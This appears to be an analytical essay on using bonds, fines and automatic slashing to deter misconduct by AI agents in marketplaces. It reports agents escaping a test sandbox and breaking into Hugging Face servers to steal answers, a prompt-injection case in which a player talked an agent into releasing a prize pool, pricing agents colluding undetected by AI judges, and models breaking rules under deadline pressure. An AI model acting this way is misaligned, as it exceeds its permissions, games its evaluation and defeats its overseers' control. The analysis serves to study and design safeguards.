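Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose using the warnings, fines and recoveries from a system like theirs to train models, but they haven't tested it. The nearest evidence comes from much simpler programs that learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. When such programs learn to charge high prices, researchers have often credited the threat of a price war. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tested this explanation and found that the trained programs retaliated against any unexpected price, even a cooperative increase. They also undercut an opponent that permanently punished undercutting.

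Language models may learn differently, but a market can train either kind of model only on the faults it detects. If checkers catch half of all faked summaries, the model may learn to write the kind they miss. Most sellers rent their models and can't retrain them, so a developer would have to collect penalty records from many sellers.

### How far simulated fines resemble real ones

None of these experiments used real money. That matters less than it would with people, because a real fine would also reach the agent only as text or a lower balance. If real and simulated fines appear identical in the model's input, it has little basis for responding to them differently, unless other cues suggest a test.

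The main limitation of the simulations is that they have no principal. After a real fine, the principal could rewrite the agent's instructions, replace the model or register under a new name, and any of these could matter more than the agent's own reaction. *Institutional AI* also gave its monitoring program complete and accurate data on what both firms produced. Nobody has such data on the quality of 300 case summaries. Most of the models in these studies are also at least a generation old now.

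### Five kinds of misconduct

Bonds work best against fraud by the principal, because the person who decides to cheat also loses the money. The agent is only a tool in this case, so the usual deterrence condition applies.

The same holds for poor or faked work when the principal knowingly uses a model that is too weak for the job. But agents also take shortcuts that nobody asked for. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents were given a set of cybersecurity problems to solve. They escaped their test environment, found an internet connection and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. A bond would have given OpenAI one more reason to isolate its agents, but the company already had good reasons. The stolen answers were correct, so a customer who checked only the answers would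 have approved the work and released the bond.

After an honest error, a bond mostly compensates the customer. It can encourage the principal to take more care, but even a careful principal's agent will make some mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The customer didn't need a bond because the airline was easy to find and could afford to pay, but he would have needed one if the chatbot's owner had been anonymous.

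When an attacker hijacks an agent through prompt injection, the agent's principal loses the bond and the attacker loses nothing. The principal, in turn, may have little reason to install filters. In November 2024, a player of Freysa, a public game, persuaded an AI agent to hand over a prize pool of about $47,000, although its instructions prohibited any transfer. Adding a penalty to those instructions would have given the player only one more instruction to argue around. A contract that capped each payment at $500 would have limited the loss regardless of what the player persuaded the agent to do.

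The simulations suggest that fines can work against collusion if an outside program detects the pattern and acts quickly. But in live markets, the colluding accounts often have nothing at stake. The coordinated reviewers on ERC-8004, for example, had posted no bond.

### Copies that fail together

*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and the copies then consult other agents. If one bond backs all the copies, penalties for a flaw they share can exhaust it in an afternoon.

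Suppose a seller runs 100 copies of an AI agent, each doing a job that would cost the customer $9,000 if it failed, and each job has a 1% chance of failing. The expected loss is $9,000. If failures are independent, a $45,000 fund, enough for five failures, covers all losses more than 99.9% of the time. If the copies instead all fail at once, because they read the same poisoned web page or received the same faulty update, there is a 1% chance of losing $900,000 and a 99% chance of losing nothing. The expected loss is still $9,000, but if the failure happens, the fund can pay each customer only $450.

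A market-wide deadline could lead agents with different owners and different models to break the same rule on the same day. In the purchasing experiment, Okamoto and colleagues had an employee tell the agent that a deadline was near. Under the softer wording and the small fine, compliance fell to 9% or below in all twelve models, which came from eleven developers. A general instruction to obey the law regardless of users' requests restored full compliance in only one of them.

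Bonds large enough for such losses may be unaffordable. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, the deterrence formula gives a stake of $376,259 for a single high-risk task. An honest agent gets the stake back, but even a reduced stake of $324,000 costs about $89 a day in lost returns. *AgentCity* concludes that only participants with cheap or idle capital could reasonably take such work, and suggests that smaller participants pool their money. But if a hundred members contribute equally, the member whose agent misbehaves loses only 1% of the stake, and so has less reason to supervise the agent.

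When capital is expensive, a larger bond can even increase the temptation to cheat. If *a* is the cost per period of locking up a dollar and β is the value today of a dollar next period, an honest agent pays *a*/(1 − β) in total for each dollar of bond, while a thief loses the dollar once. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger bond can have this effect when *a* is greater than 1 − β. With a β of 0.9, that happens when the cost of capital exceeds 10% per period.

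### Judges that share the agent's blind spots

Five independent judges who are each wrong 10% of the time will reach a wrong majority about 0.9% of the time. If all five run on one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. When the judges also share a model with the agent being judged, they may accept its errors for the same reasons the agent made them.

Judges built on different models can also miss the same thing. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes a test in which researchers adjusted the inner workings of pricing agents to make them more or less collusive. The agents' behavior ranged from 0.013 to 0.781 on the profit scale. Seven AI judges, six of them different models from the agents, read the agents' written reasoning, and none reliably tracked the change, though it was visible in the prices. A market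 would therefore do better to judge agents on their results, where it can measure them, than on their explanations.

### Alston's case for bonded penalties

Agents can cause harm together even when none of them does anything wrong. If 200 research agents each made a reasonable number of requests to a small court's website on the morning of a major ruling, they could knock it offline for a day, and the court would have nobody obvious to sue.

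Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper on such cases by Eric Alston, a law scholar at the University of Wyoming. Civil liability, he argues, needs a defendant whom the victim can identify and who can pay. It fails when harm arises from many agents interacting, or when the principal is anonymous, insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. For these cases he proposes penalties with the following features:

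- An agent needs a credential to take part in a market, and every credential requires a bond.
- The market holds the money and has first claim on it.
- Defined events trigger forfeiture automatically.
- The market can exclude an offender by its credential.
- The bond also covers third parties, including those harmed by many agents at once.

In the example, every agent that visited the court's site in the hour before it failed might lose $50 under the rule, which would give the court $10,000. Nobody would have to determine who was at fault, and agents that expected a crash would have a reason to wait. Alston also favors bonds for some principals who can be identified but have too little money for a lawsuit to deter them.

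Alston's argument relies partly on the claim that a bond affects an agent's decisions more directly than a lawsuit could, because the loss is immediate, follows a fixed rule and falls on money the agent controls. The experiments support this for some agents. But when the fine was small enough to make a violation profitable, Gemini 3 Flash broke a rule it had otherwise always obeyed. Other models complied whatever the fine, so the bond made no difference. Alston recognises that agents will adapt to any penalty rule, so he declines to propose an ideal bond.

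He also argues that blockchains with staking have already tested such institutions under hostile conditions. They have tested automatic forfeiture for provable faults, but Ethereum's slashings, which were mostly accidental, provide little evidence about harm that emerges from many agents when none of them is to blame.

*Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) studies a collective penalty that can slash every participant for one attacker's act, and notes that honest participants may be unwilling to post collateral they could lose after doing their own part. It proposes naming several participants in advance and slashing them only if all of them fail to deliver. Automatic triggers could also invite sabotage. In the court example, a seller could deliberately crash the site while its competitors' agents were using it, and each of them would lose $50.

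Broughel argues in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* that capital requirements for agents without a reachable owner work only if those agents depend on lawful services, such as a market that demands a credential. An agent that could do without such services would be mostly out of reach. The requirements also depend on agents wanting to accumulate capital, which Broughel considers a reasonable assumption but not always true.

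*How to Count AIs* instead proposes giving agents a form of legal entity, the "A-corp", so that victims have a defendant to sue. It predicts that A-corps would settle into stable organisations with coherent goals and respond rationally to liability. This prediction is still theoretical, and an A-corp would still need enough money to pay its victims.

### Bonds and disputes in live markets

Many live markets hold back the buyer's payment instead of asking the seller for a bond. Virtuals, one of the largest, had reported 1.77 million paid jobs by more than 18,000 agents by the end of March 2026, according to *When AI Agents Own Assets* (2026), a blog post by the infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz. Virtuals helped develop ERC-8183, the escrow standard with a named evaluator, which doesn't require a bond from the seller. These job counts don't measure how often evaluators reject work or whether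 sellers have lost anything beyond their fee.

Withholding the fee is itself a substantial penalty. For the $9,000 archive review, a seller caught faking would lose the $9,000 fee and $2,000 of future business. That is enough to deter the seller from faking the work to save $8,000 if the evaluator catches at least 73% of fakes. If the evaluator catches only half, deterrence also requires a $5,000 bond, compared with $14,000 when the buyer pays in advance.

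The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened its agent marketplace to developers on 30 June 2026. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reports that fifty firms had taken part in a private trial and that deploying an agent doesn't require a standard OKX account. Ramesh mentions no bond for sellers and no case of a penalty. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* names GenLayer as the partner supplying tools for resolving disputes. GenLayer's validators use language models to reach decisions, so they could miss some of the same errors that the agents miss.

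The parts of the marketplace's payment system that hold payments and resolve disputes were still under development when Blockport's *OKX launches Agent Payments Protocol for AI payments* described the system. OKX calls the system its "production protocol" and lists both functions in a post about the standard that Crapis and colleagues drafted. Neither account shows how a real dispute ended.

Olas, a network for running agents, requires operators to put up a bond when they register an agent for a service. The shared account that controls the service can slash the bond. If one agent runs the service alone, that agent would have to slash its own bond. Olas also has staking programs, which pay agents for reaching a target level of activity but don't penalise bad work. Inactive agents earn nothing and can lose their place, but their owners get the stake back.

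Claw Earn, a smaller market, requires workers to post a stake. New workers stake 30% on their first job and 20% on the next two, according to AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Agent API Reference*. If a worker misses the first deadline, the contract slashes the stake and refunds the buyer, according to AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn*. A missed deadline can be proved, but the buyer decides whether the work is good enough. If the buyer does nothing for 48 hours, the work is automatically approved, which leaves little time to check a whole archive. Slashed stakes can go to the platform, so it may profit from a worker's failure. The published rules don't show whether any worker has lost a stake.

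ClawTasks, a similar market, also designed its paid jobs around a worker's stake. By 7 February 2026 it was offering only unpaid tasks, according to StartClaw's *ClawTasks quick start* (2026), an unofficial guide.
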